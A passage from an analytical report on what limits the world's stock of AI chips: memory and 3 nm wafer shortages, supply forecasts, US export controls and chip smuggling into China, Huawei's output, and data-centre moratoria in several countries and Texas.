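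Sales of AI computing power could hardly grow 2.5-fold that year unless processors became much cheaper or other buyers spent more. The forecast predates signs of weaker memory demand in the autumn, so it may overstate the shortage. But it shows that a projection based on total capital spending can be badly wrong when component prices change this much.

### Why memory makers did not expand sooner

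Memory makers entered the AI boom with too much inventory, about 31 weeks' worth in early 2023 according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider®*. Most were losing money, and SemiWiki found that only Samsung kept investing more than it needed to maintain its existing plants. As a result, when AI companies wanted more memory, the fabs that makers might have started in 2023 and opened in 2025 or 2026 did not exist.

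Memory makers can't fill this gap quickly because they lack clean rooms, the halls where chips are made. A speck of dust can ruin a chip, so the air needs constant filtering, and the building must also supply very pure water, gases and a lot of power. Manufacturers can install machines only once enough of the building is ready. A new memory fab costs $15–20 billion and takes several years to open, according to *AI Has a Memory Problem* from the Washington think tank CSIS. CIGI's *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone* puts the minimum at two years, so a company that decided to build when HBM supply tightened in mid-2025 would have its first output in mid-2027 at the earliest.

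Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron and Kioxia expect volume production from new fabs in late 2027 or 2028, according to Fortune (2026). Micron expects its next Idaho fab to produce its first wafers in mid-2027. It expects a second Idaho fab to follow in late 2028 and a New York fab to open after 2030.

Producers also gain from scarcity. In June 2026 the market research firm IDC (2026) attributed part of the shortage to "deliberate supply discipline", meaning that producers put profits ahead of volume. Producers are also cautious because of past gluts. Ben Bajarin, an analyst at Creative Strategies, told Tom's Hardware that "everybody's very concerned about overcapacity".

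### TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers and substrates

In 2025 Apple alone probably used more 3 nm wafers than all AI chip designers combined. That changed in 2026, when Nvidia's Rubin, Google's newest TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3 all moved to TSMC's 3 nm process. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI takes just under 60 per cent of 3 nm output in 2026 and will take 86 per cent in 2027. These shares include the central processors and networking chips in AI servers.

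TSMC had not prepared for the surge in AI chip demand, having invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022. In January 2026, Wei told investors that cloud companies saw TSMC's silicon, rather than electricity, as their bottleneck, Stratechery reported. TSMC also refused requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more AI chips, according to Maruccia's *TSMC struggles to meet surging AI chip demand amid data center boom*.

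The price of a 3 nm wafer is a poor measure of this shortage, because TSMC doesn't simply sell to the highest bidder. TSMC plans to start making 3 nm chips in Arizona and 2 nm chips in Japan in 2027.

Substrates are the layered boards that connect a packaged chip to the rest of the server. Some contain T-glass, a glass-fibre cloth that helps keep large packages flat. Fusion Worldwide, a distributor of electronic components, lists both among the limits on AI systems and claims that suppliers could sell 20 to 50 per cent more if they had the capacity. That claim covers several kinds of component, and a distributor benefits when buyers fear shortages, so it is too weak to support a separate estimate of how many fewer AI chips have been made because of the lack of substrates.

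### What phone and PC makers lost

AI companies can get more wafers only if other buyers give them up. Chiam and colleagues estimate that smartphone makers ordered 437,000 of TSMC's 3 nm wafers for 2026. Moving a quarter of these to AI chips would yield about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million more Google TPU v7s. Moving 5 per cent would yield about 100,000 more Rubins or 300,000 more TPUs.

At 2.33 H100e each, 1.5 million TPUs amount to 3.5 million H100e. They would make the stock at the end of 2026 about 7 per cent larger, which is less than a month's growth. Rubins are much faster, so they would probably add more.

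The extra chips would also need memory. Each Rubin has 288 gigabytes of HBM, so 700,000 would raise the year's HBM demand by about 5 per cent, based on SemiAnalysis's estimate of that demand. Phone makers could in principle free some memory as well. SemiAnalysis estimates that a 25 per cent drop in shipments of consumer devices would release ordinary DRAM equal to nearly 80 per cent of 2026 HBM demand. But HBM takes three to four times as many wafers as the same amount of ordinary DRAM, so the freed capacity would make only 20 to 27 per cent of the HBM needed.

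SemiAnalysis expected shipments of consumer devices to fall by 10 to 15 per cent, in line with the forecasts CNAS cites for phones and PCs. Memory makers had probably already planned for such a drop, so AI companies cannot count on it to free up extra memory.

Expensive memory raises phone prices, so people buy fewer phones and phone makers order fewer 3 nm processors, which leaves wafers for AI. Fortune reported that entry-level 5G phones in India became about 30 per cent more expensive between October 2025 and May 2026. Sony raised PlayStation 5 prices by up to $150, and Apple warned investors that memory costs would reduce its profit margins.

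Some companies have changed what they sell. Micron closed Crucial, its consumer brand, and some computer makers have begun shipping less powerful machines, according to Maruccia's *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand*. TeamGroup, a Taiwanese maker of memory modules, earned 64.6 per cent of its revenue from corporate customers in the first nine months of 2026, up from 24.6 per cent a year earlier.

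Data centres were on course to use about 70 per cent of the world's memory output in 2026. CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* reports that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron acknowledge favouring high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

### When supply may catch up

Forecasts of the end range from late 2027 to 2030. The table lists them by date.

| Forecaster | Date | Market | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
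| Chiam and colleagues | March 2026 | TSMC's 3 nm wafers | Too little capacity until about March 2028 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | HBM | Shortage lasts through 2027 |
| IDC | June 2026 | Memory | Shortage lasts beyond 2027 in key segments |
| Micron | September 2026 | All memory | Tighter in fiscal 2027 and 2028 than in 2026 |
| SK Hynix | October 2026 | All memory | Demand exceeds supply until 2030 |
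| TeamGroup | November 2026 | DRAM | Balance in late 2028 at the earliest |
| TrendForce, base case | November 2026 | Ordinary DRAM | Prices level off in late 2027 and fall from early 2028 |
| TrendForce, weak demand | November 2026 | Ordinary DRAM | Prices fall from the last quarter of 2027 |

Digitec's *Trendforce* gives three reasons why TrendForce and the memory makers disagree: TrendForce had later information, it forecast only the price of ordinary DRAM, and the makers gain from warning of scarcity when they negotiate prices. Tom's Hardware's *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* reports that Acer's chief executive, Jason Chen, has accused the makers of exaggerating for that last reason. But *Intel CEO warns of 2027 memory crunch and tighter CPU supply* (Fan, 2026) reports that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, also said the 2027 shortage could be worse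 than that of 2026, and Intel gains no such advantage from warning of scarce memory.

TrendForce's forecast depends on weaker demand as well as new fabs. UDN's *TrendForce：兩因素影響2028年DRAM合約價走跌風險升溫* reports that TrendForce expects makers of consumer electronics to stop accepting higher prices and server shipments to grow more slowly in 2028. So lower prices would not necessarily mean that AI companies could buy all the HBM they wanted.

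Maruccia cites a widely repeated estimate by analysts that supply will meet only about 60 per cent of HBM demand at the end of 2027. The same article gives a forecast that output will grow 7.5 per cent a year, when closing the gap requires 12 per cent. After two years, the slower growth would leave output only 8 per cent below the level needed, far less than a 40 per cent gap, so the growth rates probably refer to all DRAM and the 60 per cent to HBM alone. In September 2026 Counterpoint Research forecast a much larger expansion, with DRAM capacity rising 50 per cent between 2026 and 2028.

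### How much larger the stock would have been

Sales of AI computing power can grow quickly even during a supply shortage. In 2023, they rose almost sixfold on a quarterly basis, although packaging limited the supply of AI chips. Epoch AI's figures imply that in 2025 the number of wafers TSMC could package grew 1.8-fold, while sales of computing power grew 2.7-fold. Much of the difference is probably due to newer chips that provide more computing power per packaged wafer.

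Nobody can count the chips that a shortage prevented, and inflated order books are a poor guide to the number. It also depends on which step would have limited output next, which in 2024 was the supply of HBM. Even with unlimited packaging, the four designers could have made at most about 50 per cent more chips before using up the world's HBM, and that assumes every other buyer received none.

The next table shows how much this case and two others would change the stock of AI chips. The estimates assume sales of 4.8 million H100e in 2024 and, if sales grow 2.5-fold, about 33 million in 2026.

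| Assumption | Date | Actual or projected stock (million H100e) | Stock without the limit | Larger by | Earlier by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited packaging in 2024, and AI chip designers get all HBM | End of 2024 | 6.9 | 9.4 | 36% | 4 months |
| A quarter of phone makers' 3 nm wafers become TPUs in 2026 | End of 2026 | 53 | 56 | 7% | Under a month |
| AI chip sales triple in 2026 | End of 2026 | 53 | 118 | About 120% | Nearly 11 months |

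The last row applies Wei's estimate that demand was about three times supply. This gives an unrealistically high upper limit, because the estimate also covers phone chips and may include duplicate orders. At the B300's price of about $17,000 per H100e, the additional 65 million H100e would cost $1.1 trillion, about as much as the annual rate of AI capital spending that Epoch AI expected for 2026. Buyers would also need memory, data centres and power for these chips.

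Removing a single bottleneck would therefore have put the stock weeks or a few months ahead, because another bottleneck would soon have limited production. An early gain would also have shrunk as a share of the stock. The 2.5 million extra H100e in 2024 would have made the stock only 12 per cent larger at the end of 2025, a size it would otherwise have reached six or seven weeks later. For a larger effect, packaging, memory and wafer production would have had to expand together from 2023, and the evidence doesn't show how much of that extra output AI companies could have paid for and installed.

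### The risk of overcapacity

Some analysts worry more about overcapacity after the shortage. In *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (CSIS, September 2026), Howell counts both the present shortages and future overcapacity among the problems that AI demand raises for the memory market. Memory makers have overbuilt for decades. High prices lead them all to expand at once, the new fabs open at about the same time, and prices collapse. One expert told Fortune to expect the "same cycle, except bigger amplitude".

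In June 2026 Samsung, SK and Naver announced plans for chip plants and data centres worth $880 billion, over half of South Korea's annual GDP, according to Gray's *Korea’s Stock Market Crashed $1 Trillion*. Counterpoint Research warns of double ordering. Between 22 June and 16 July SK Hynix's shares lost 38 per cent and Samsung's 29 per cent. But DRAM revenue rose by almost 25 per cent from the second to the third quarter, so the fall in share prices was not a sign that a glut had begun.

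A memory glut could mean faster or slower growth in the stock of AI chips, depending on its cause. If new fabs caused the glut, HBM would become cheaper and AI companies could buy more chips with the same money. If AI companies caused it by cutting their orders, sales of AI chips would fall along with memory prices. TrendForce's weak-demand case is closer to the second, since server makers cut purchases and suppliers run down their inventories.

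The 2026 contracts may soften a future slump for memory makers. Micron has signed 16 long-term agreements that include minimum prices and cash deposits and cover $100 billion of future sales. If demand falls, customers will bear part of the loss, and Micron will have less reason to stop building fabs than it had in 2023.

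## Export controls on AI chips for China

Since October 2022 the United States has limited which AI chips Chinese companies may buy. By the end of 2025 China probably held about a quarter less AI computing power than it would have without these controls, and the shortfall may reach about half by the end of 2026. The world's stock is at most a few per cent smaller, because other buyers took most of the factory capacity that would have made chips for China.

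### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, issued its first rule on AI chips on 7 October 2022. The rule required exporters to get a licence for chips, such as Nvidia's A100, that were fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as the A100 and H100 but exchanged data more slowly.

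BIS closed this gap in October 2023 with much stricter limits on chips' arithmetic speed. The limits took effect on 17 November, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15 per cent of the H200's arithmetic speed but has fast memory, so it runs trained models well. The table shows estimates of how many chips China bought legally, taken from *How Much Compute Does China Have?* in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology.

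| Nvidia chip | Legal sales to China ended | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 | October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

With a few AMD chips, legal imports came to about 460,000 H100e. Chips redesigned to fit the rules made up about 400,000 of that.

In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Chinese chip designers were buying from South Korea. Chinese firms had already stockpiled more than 10 million HBM stacks, enough for one to two million of Huawei's Ascend chips, according to Epoch AI. If all of them were Ascend 910Cs, they would provide 0.8 to 1.5 million H100e, at least as much as Huawei's entire output up to then. The stockpile therefore postponed most of the rule's effect until 2026.

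The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have gone much further. It would have limited many countries, from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia, to about 50,000 H100s each in total from 2025 to 2027, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025). BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, so a forecast based on the published limits would have been wrong within four months.

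In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to export the H20 to China, which stopped sales there. It lifted the restriction in July, but China then restricted H20 imports, and sales did not resume.

President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the faster H200 to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the terms that BIS set in January 2026. China could receive at most half as many chips as American customers did, a third party had to test the chips in the United States, and the government charged a 25 per cent tariff. Sales to China could not reduce the production capacity available to American customers.

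By May 2026, Nvidia and AMD had applied to sell 3.4 million chips to China under these terms, and the Commerce Department had approved just over 879,000 (Goel, *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms*). Alibaba got permission for 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips it wanted (Business Today, *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*).

Few of the approved chips reached mainland China. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that H200 exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). In August China began letting in some H200s under its own import licences. But most of each company's allowance, reportedly up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of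 licensed chips to Chinese customers in the three months to 25 October, about 2.2 per cent of its data-centre revenue. In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the chips but did not explain why.

Financial Express also reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. This is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's revenue. Sales in the previous quarter were under 1 per cent of data-centre revenue, so sales over the two quarters totalled at most about $3.5 billion. That would be less than $6,000 per chip, far below any plausible price. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of these sales or the reported number is too high.

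Until November 2026, Chinese companies could also rent chips they were not allowed to buy, in data centres that others owned in countries such as Malaysia. A BIS rule released on 16 November requires suppliers to get a licence if they know that a data centre, anywhere in the world, will give companies based in China more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*. The threshold equals about 750 H100s, The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* reported. Data centres that already serve such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

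The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though American companies there are exempt if they report their purchases monthly. If a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

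BIS has changed the terms for selling chips to China at least every 18 months since 2022. A scenario that keeps the limits unchanged until 2030 would therefore need a reason to expect more stability than there has been so far.

### China's share of the world's computing power

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an October 2026 estimate that about 10 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in China and 72 per cent in the United States. The estimate is based on customs records and domestic production, and the Chinese figure includes chips that China made itself.

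The next table gives a rough estimate for each year, adding ChinaTalk's counts of legal imports and domestic chips to Epoch AI's estimates of smuggling. The figure for 2024 also uses Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, which puts legal deliveries of Nvidia chips that year at about 1 million, mostly slow ones. The projection for 2026 assumes as much smuggling as in 2025, Epoch AI's forecast of Huawei's output, and 120,000 H200s (Nvidia's $2.4 billion of sales at an assumed $20,000 each).

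| End of year | Chips in China (million H100e) | World stock (million H100e) | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 10% |
| 2024 | 0.7 | 6.9 | 10% |
| 2025 | 2.0 | 20 | 10% |
| 2026 (projected) | 3.5 | 53 | 7% |

China's share of the world's AI chips stayed level through 2025 because its stock of domestic and smuggled chips grew as fast as the world's stock. The share probably fell in 2026, though the projection leaves out Chinese makers other than Huawei. Those makers had supplied the equivalent of about 200,000 H100s by the end of 2025.

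Europe 2031 puts China's share at only about 5 per cent measured in H100e and 11.5 per cent measured in gigawatts. These figures probably leave out smuggled chips, since legal imports and Huawei's chips come to about 6 per cent of the world's H100e. At about 550 watts per H100e, the smuggled chips would draw almost 0.4 GW, which would raise China's share of chip power to around 15 per cent. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) also puts China's share at 15 per cent, but of the computing performance of the supercomputers in its dataset, which doesn't cover every AI chip.

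Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images of buildings and cooling equipment to estimate that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100e and supplies 170 megawatts to its computers. Its computing capacity is 7 per cent of that of the largest AI data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Land clearing began in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025. The site's capacity has since quadrupled, but Epoch AI expects it to reach only 141,000 H100e by early 2028.

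### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Part of the evidence comes from indictments and press investigations, which allege that almost 300,000 H100e left the legal supply chain. Prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of chips. Another 50,000 chips appear to be missing from the data centres of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore.

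Epoch AI lowers the total from alleged smuggling cases because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then assumes that investigators detect only about a quarter of smuggling and scales the total up to 530,000 H100e. A separate calculation multiplies the number of dealers in China by the chips each one sells and gives 700,000. The detection rate is the weakest part of the first estimate because it is based on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, and nobody knows whether chip smuggling is as easy to detect.

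The estimate is 159,000 H100e for 2024 and 480,000 for 2025. CNAS (2025) put the 2024 figure at about 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The Supermicro indictment led ChinaTalk to raise its 2025 estimate by 30 per cent, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

Trade statistics provide some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI. At the B300's price of about $17,000 per H100e, the $3.2 billion difference would pay for at most 190,000 H100e.

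Smuggling may have made up for most of the computing power that China lost when H20 sales stopped in April 2025. Nvidia's H20 sales fell by $4 billion in the following quarter, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. At the H20's average price of about $12,000, this was roughly 330,000 chips, or 50,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). In about the same three months, smugglers sold at least $1 billion of chips in China, according to a Financial Times investigation that Epoch AI cites. Many were Nvidia B200s, and Epoch AI puts the total at about 44,000 H100e. However, some of this smuggling would have happened even if H20 sales had continued, and for running finished models, a B200 replaces fewer H20s than its H100e rating implies.

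Renting adds more computing power than smuggling, and less is known about it. ChinaTalk estimates from known projects and tender documents that Chinese companies could use about 1.03 million H100e abroad, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million. Most of these chips are in Southeast Asia, including a cluster that Oracle and ByteDance, TikTok's owner, use in Johor, Malaysia. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives wider bounds, from 670,000 to 9 million H100e. The upper bound is a ceiling rather than an estimate, because it is based on the computing power American cloud companies have left after serving American AI labs.

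ChinaTalk puts China's total, including rented chips, at 2.8 million H100e, or 14 per cent of the world's stock. In a companion article, ChinaTalk estimated what China's AI companies would need to train and run their models, and also arrived at 2.8 million. The second estimate involved a lot of guesswork, by its author's own account, so the match is weaker support for the first than it appears.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because data takes too long to travel between China and a data centre abroad. The delay seems unlikely to matter much, since chips in a training run mostly exchange data with one another inside the data centre. Chinese rules on sending user data abroad may be a greater obstacle.

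### What limits Huawei

Huawei made about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, and Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million in 2026. Those 1.5 million would amount to 880,000 H100e, less than 4 per cent of the 23 million H100e that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, which first shipped in 2022.

Memory limits the number of chips. The table shows where Epoch AI thinks Huawei gets it in 2026.

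| Memory | Huawei chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower Chinese memory instead of HBM | 750,000 |
| Stockpiled HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Without foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Huawei could make 990,000 chips in 2026, equivalent to about 500,000 Nvidia H100s. Its output would reach the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2028, roughly 1 per cent of Nvidia's. This assumes that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, increases the wafers it uses for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month at the end of 2028.

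More high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would be of limited help to Huawei because its processors are also falling behind. US controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, so SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, can fit only about half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC. In Epoch AI's model, even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese firms supplied, it would produce only 11 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

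### What China would hold without the controls

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that importing 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. This estimate covers only one possible export decision. Estimating the effect of all the controls since 2022 requires an assumption about what Chinese companies would have bought without them.

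Suppose that without controls, Chinese companies had bought 15 per cent of the computing power Nvidia sold, the same share of its sales that its China-specific chips made up while they were legal. Suppose also that these companies had no reason to smuggle chips and that Chinese chip production was unchanged. Nvidia's chips account for about 12 million H100e of the world's stock at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI expects another 23 million in 2026.

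| China's stock | End of 2025 (million H100e) | End of 2026 (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| With the controls | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Without them, at 15% of Nvidia's sales | 2.7 | 7.0 |
| Shortfall | 25% | 50% |
| Without them, at 25% of Nvidia's sales | 3.9 | 10.5 |
| Shortfall | 48% | 67% |

The licence applications suggest that 15 per cent is about right for 2026. At 15 per cent, China would buy 3.45 million H100e that year, and Nvidia and AMD applied to sell it 3.4 million chips, most or all of them about as fast as an H100 or slightly faster. But the companies may have asked for more than they need because they expected the regulator to cut their requests.

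In the 15 per cent case, China's stock would have reached 3.5 million H100e in spring 2026, so the controls delayed it by almost nine months. American rules caused only part of this delay. If every H200 that the United States had approved by May had been delivered and used in China, the shortfall at the end of 2026 would be about 39 per cent instead of 50. The difference of 11 percentage points comes from China's import restrictions and Nvidia's decision to stop shipping.

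Chinese companies lost less computing power than the table shows because they could rent chips abroad. At the end of 2025, chips in China and rented chips abroad totaled about 3 million H100e, more than the 2.7 million China would have held without controls. Chinese companies would have rented some chips abroad even without controls, so the controls still left them worse off. If BIS enforces the November 2026 rule strictly, the loss will be closer to the table's figures.

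### Redistribution and reduction

When export controls bar one country's buyers, the chips go to other countries, as long as buyers there want more than they can get. Europe 2031 assumes that this applies to AI chips in general, because factories already produce close to their maximum regardless of where the chips go. In March 2026, Nvidia decided to use the H200's factory capacity for Vera Rubin chips, which fits this assumption.

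The H20 is a harder test of whether chips barred from China can be sold elsewhere, because Nvidia had already made them when the April 2025 rule stopped the sales. It wrote down their value, and could have reversed most of the write-down if other buyers had wanted the chips. In the next quarter it sold about $650 million of H20s outside China and reversed $180 million of the write-down, according to Geopolitechs. Those sales were only about a sixth of the $4 billion fall in H20 revenue. Customers who could buy an H200 had little use for a chip with 15 per cent of its arithmetic speed.

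Finished chips designed for one market were therefore hard to redistribute. But this had little effect on the world's stock, because the missing sales of about 50,000 H100e were under 2 per cent of an average quarter's sales in 2025.

The rules may have reduced the world's computing power more while H20 sales were still legal. Each H20 used HBM and advanced packaging that could have gone into a full-speed chip. If the 1.5 million H20s had been H100s or H200s, the world would have had almost 1.3 million more H100e at the end of 2025. On that assumption, the October 2023 rule left the world's stock 6 per cent smaller, a delay of about three and a half weeks. This is an upper limit, since some H20s may have used processor dies that were too faulty for faster chips.

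The HBM controls, by contrast, make the world's stock of AI chips grow faster, measured in H100e, when HBM that Huawei would have bought goes to Nvidia instead. This is because Nvidia's 2026 chips provide 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's, according to Epoch AI.

If 600,000 H200s are waiting in Hong Kong, they count towards the world's stock of AI chips but are not yet in operation. They would be about 1 per cent of the stock projected for the end of 2026, and they would sit idle only until China admitted them or someone else installed them.

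A ban on sales to China would leave world sales unchanged only if chips were scarce enough for other buyers to take China's share. In a glut, the ban would leave some factory capacity idle. If China would otherwise buy 15 per cent of Nvidia's output, and Nvidia supplies 60 per cent of the world's computing power, world sales would fall by up to 9 per cent. An agreed limit covering all countries would reduce sales even in a shortage, because the chips could not be sold elsewhere.

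### Whether the controls sped up Chinese production

Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China would benefit their Chinese competitors. Epoch AI describes how this could happen. Chinese AI companies that can't buy Nvidia's chips run more of their work on Huawei's and find faults in Huawei's software, which Huawei can fix before designing its next chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train some. A Huawei executive has claimed that Chinese chip companies have largely overcome the American restrictions, but Huawei benefits if people believe this.

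Against Huang's view, Hugging Face points out that China had been developing its own chips for years before the AI boom. China also kept out H20s and H200s after the United States had agreed to sell them, so its government seems willing to protect domestic chipmakers even without export controls. Supporters of Huang's view could reply that the controls convinced it to protect them. Chinese AI companies still prefer Nvidia's chips when they can get them. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia, even though Huawei had sent engineers to help.

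The two kinds of control probably have opposite effects on Huawei's chip output. Limits on Nvidia's sales bring Huawei more customers, while limits on lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) make it harder for Huawei to meet that demand. Huawei's leading chip of 2025 still contained processor dies from TSMC and HBM from South Korea, so much of the growth in output counted as domestic depended on foreign parts that the controls are meant to block. Extra customers can't have added many chips in 2026, because the supply of memory, rather than demand, limited Huawei's production.

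The limits on HBM may have a different effect in the long run, because they give CXMT a reason to expand that it would lack if Huawei could buy Korean memory. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030 in an optimistic case for Chinese memory production. But buying 15 per cent of Nvidia's expected sales in 2028 would give China about 15 million. So even if Huawei would have made no chips in 2030 without the controls, its output that year would only about match the computing power China could have bought from Nvidia two years earlier.

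## Moratoria on building data centres

A moratorium on data centres stops companies from building or connecting the places where AI chips run, but it doesn't stop anyone from making or buying the chips. In 2026 New York and Texas became the first American states to impose such pauses, and in November voters elected several governors who had promised more. The pauses have had little effect on the world's computing power so far, because they mostly cover projects that have not started, and slow construction and a lack of electricity hold up far more capacity.

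### Chips without a place to run

When a planned site lacks a permit or a grid connection, its owner can store the chips, send them to another site or run them on private generators, usually gas turbines. If the owner stores them, fewer chips operate than in the baseline projection, but the total stock stays the same as in the baseline. Sales fall only if buyers cancel or postpone orders.

How soon a rule takes effect depends on the stage at which it applies. A halt on building permits reduces the operating stock a year or two later, when the blocked data centres would have opened. A halt on connecting finished buildings takes effect immediately but is easier to undo, because once it is lifted, owners can switch on the buildings and install stored chips within weeks. After a permit halt ends, stored chips cannot be used until builders finish the data centres.

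Data centre owners can partly offset a pause in building by replacing old chips. An Nvidia A100 needs about three times as much power per H100e as Google's TPU v7, so replacing A100s with TPU v7s could roughly triple a site's computing capacity on the same power supply. A limit on gigawatts therefore reduces H100e by a smaller percentage than it reduces gigawatts.

Amazon already stores some chips because it lacks power for them. According to Singh (2026), in *Explained*, Business Insider obtained internal emails in which Amazon expected $5 billion of Nvidia server racks in August 2026 and about $3 billion a month afterwards. Some of the racks went to warehouses. At about $17,000 per H100e, $5 billion buys at most 290,000 H100e, or about three days of world sales in 2026. These racks would need up to 230 megawatts (MW). IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On*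 says the emails don't prove that all the racks are idle, and Amazon says keeping finished hardware close to where it will be installed is good practice.

Infobae's *Amazon guarda en depósitos servidores de IA por USD 5.000 millones* (2026) reports that Ed Zitron, a critic of the AI boom, estimated in September that companies had $200 billion to $300 billion of chips in storage or without power. At the same price, that would be 12 to 18 million H100e, or roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the stock at the time. An ordinary installation lag of four to seven months would leave the same share of chips switched off, so even if the estimate is right, it doesn't prove there is a power crisis.

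Buyers keep ordering because chips are scarce and they don't want to lose their place in the queue. But a chip that sits uninstalled for six months loses a tenth of its five-year useful life and falls behind newer chips. A buyer who expects chips to sit for longer than the roughly six months it takes to obtain them would do better to order later. Amazon has not reached that point. In August it announced plans with Nvidia to install two million more GPUs in 2027 and 2028.

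### Singapore, Dublin and the Netherlands

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, when they used about 7 per cent of its electricity. It began accepting applications again in 2022 and in 2023 awarded about 80 MW to four applicants, a small addition to the more than 1,000 MW it already had. Much of the growth went across the border to Johor in Malaysia, which had about 10 MW of data centres in 2021 and several hundred by 2025. The pause probably gave Johor an early start rather than causing the whole boom, because Johor also had cheap land and most of its boom came after the pause ended, when demand for AI had surged and Chinese companies were looking for chips to rent abroad.

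In Dublin, the limit applied to grid connections. In November 2021 Ireland's energy regulator told grid operators to favour data centres that were outside congested areas and could generate their own power or reduce demand when supply was short. The national grid operator then indicated that it would connect no new data centres in the Dublin area until about 2028. Those with existing contracts could still expand, and data centres' share of Ireland's metered electricity rose from 14 per cent in 2021 to 22 per cent in 2024. Some developers turned to gas generators. In December 2025 the regulator replaced the policy with one that requires new data centres to provide generation or storage equal to their demand.

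In February 2022, the Dutch government imposed a nine-month ban on new data centres that would cover more than 10 hectares and use at least 70 MW. It then restricted them to two areas in the north where such data centres already stood. That year, Meta abandoned plans for a campus of about 200 MW at Zeewolde after local and national opposition, and announced a large data centre in Talavera de la Reina, Spain. It may have planned the Spanish site regardless of what happened at Zeewolde.

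Each of the three governments limited growth in one place without shutting down existing data centres, and companies could still build in other countries. None of these cases shows what would happen if many large markets paused at once.

### The Texas pauses

Texas has 88.4 GW of planned data centres, more than any other state, according to Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers*. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a connection to the state's main grid. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) states that none of these projects could move forward until the audit was complete. The audit covers each project's subsidies, ownership, power and water supply, and effects on neighbours.

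The grid operator, ERCOT, suspended its first joint study of large power users the same day. It also stopped letting data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more switch on. Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) argues that the order is not a moratorium on development, because its purpose is to check whether projects comply with existing rules. For the owner of a finished building, the order has the same effect as a moratorium while it lasts. But few projects were close to opening. ERCOT expected six large users in its August assessment of grid stability, one of the steps before connection, and at most 17 in November's. It expected the audit to take several months but less than nine.

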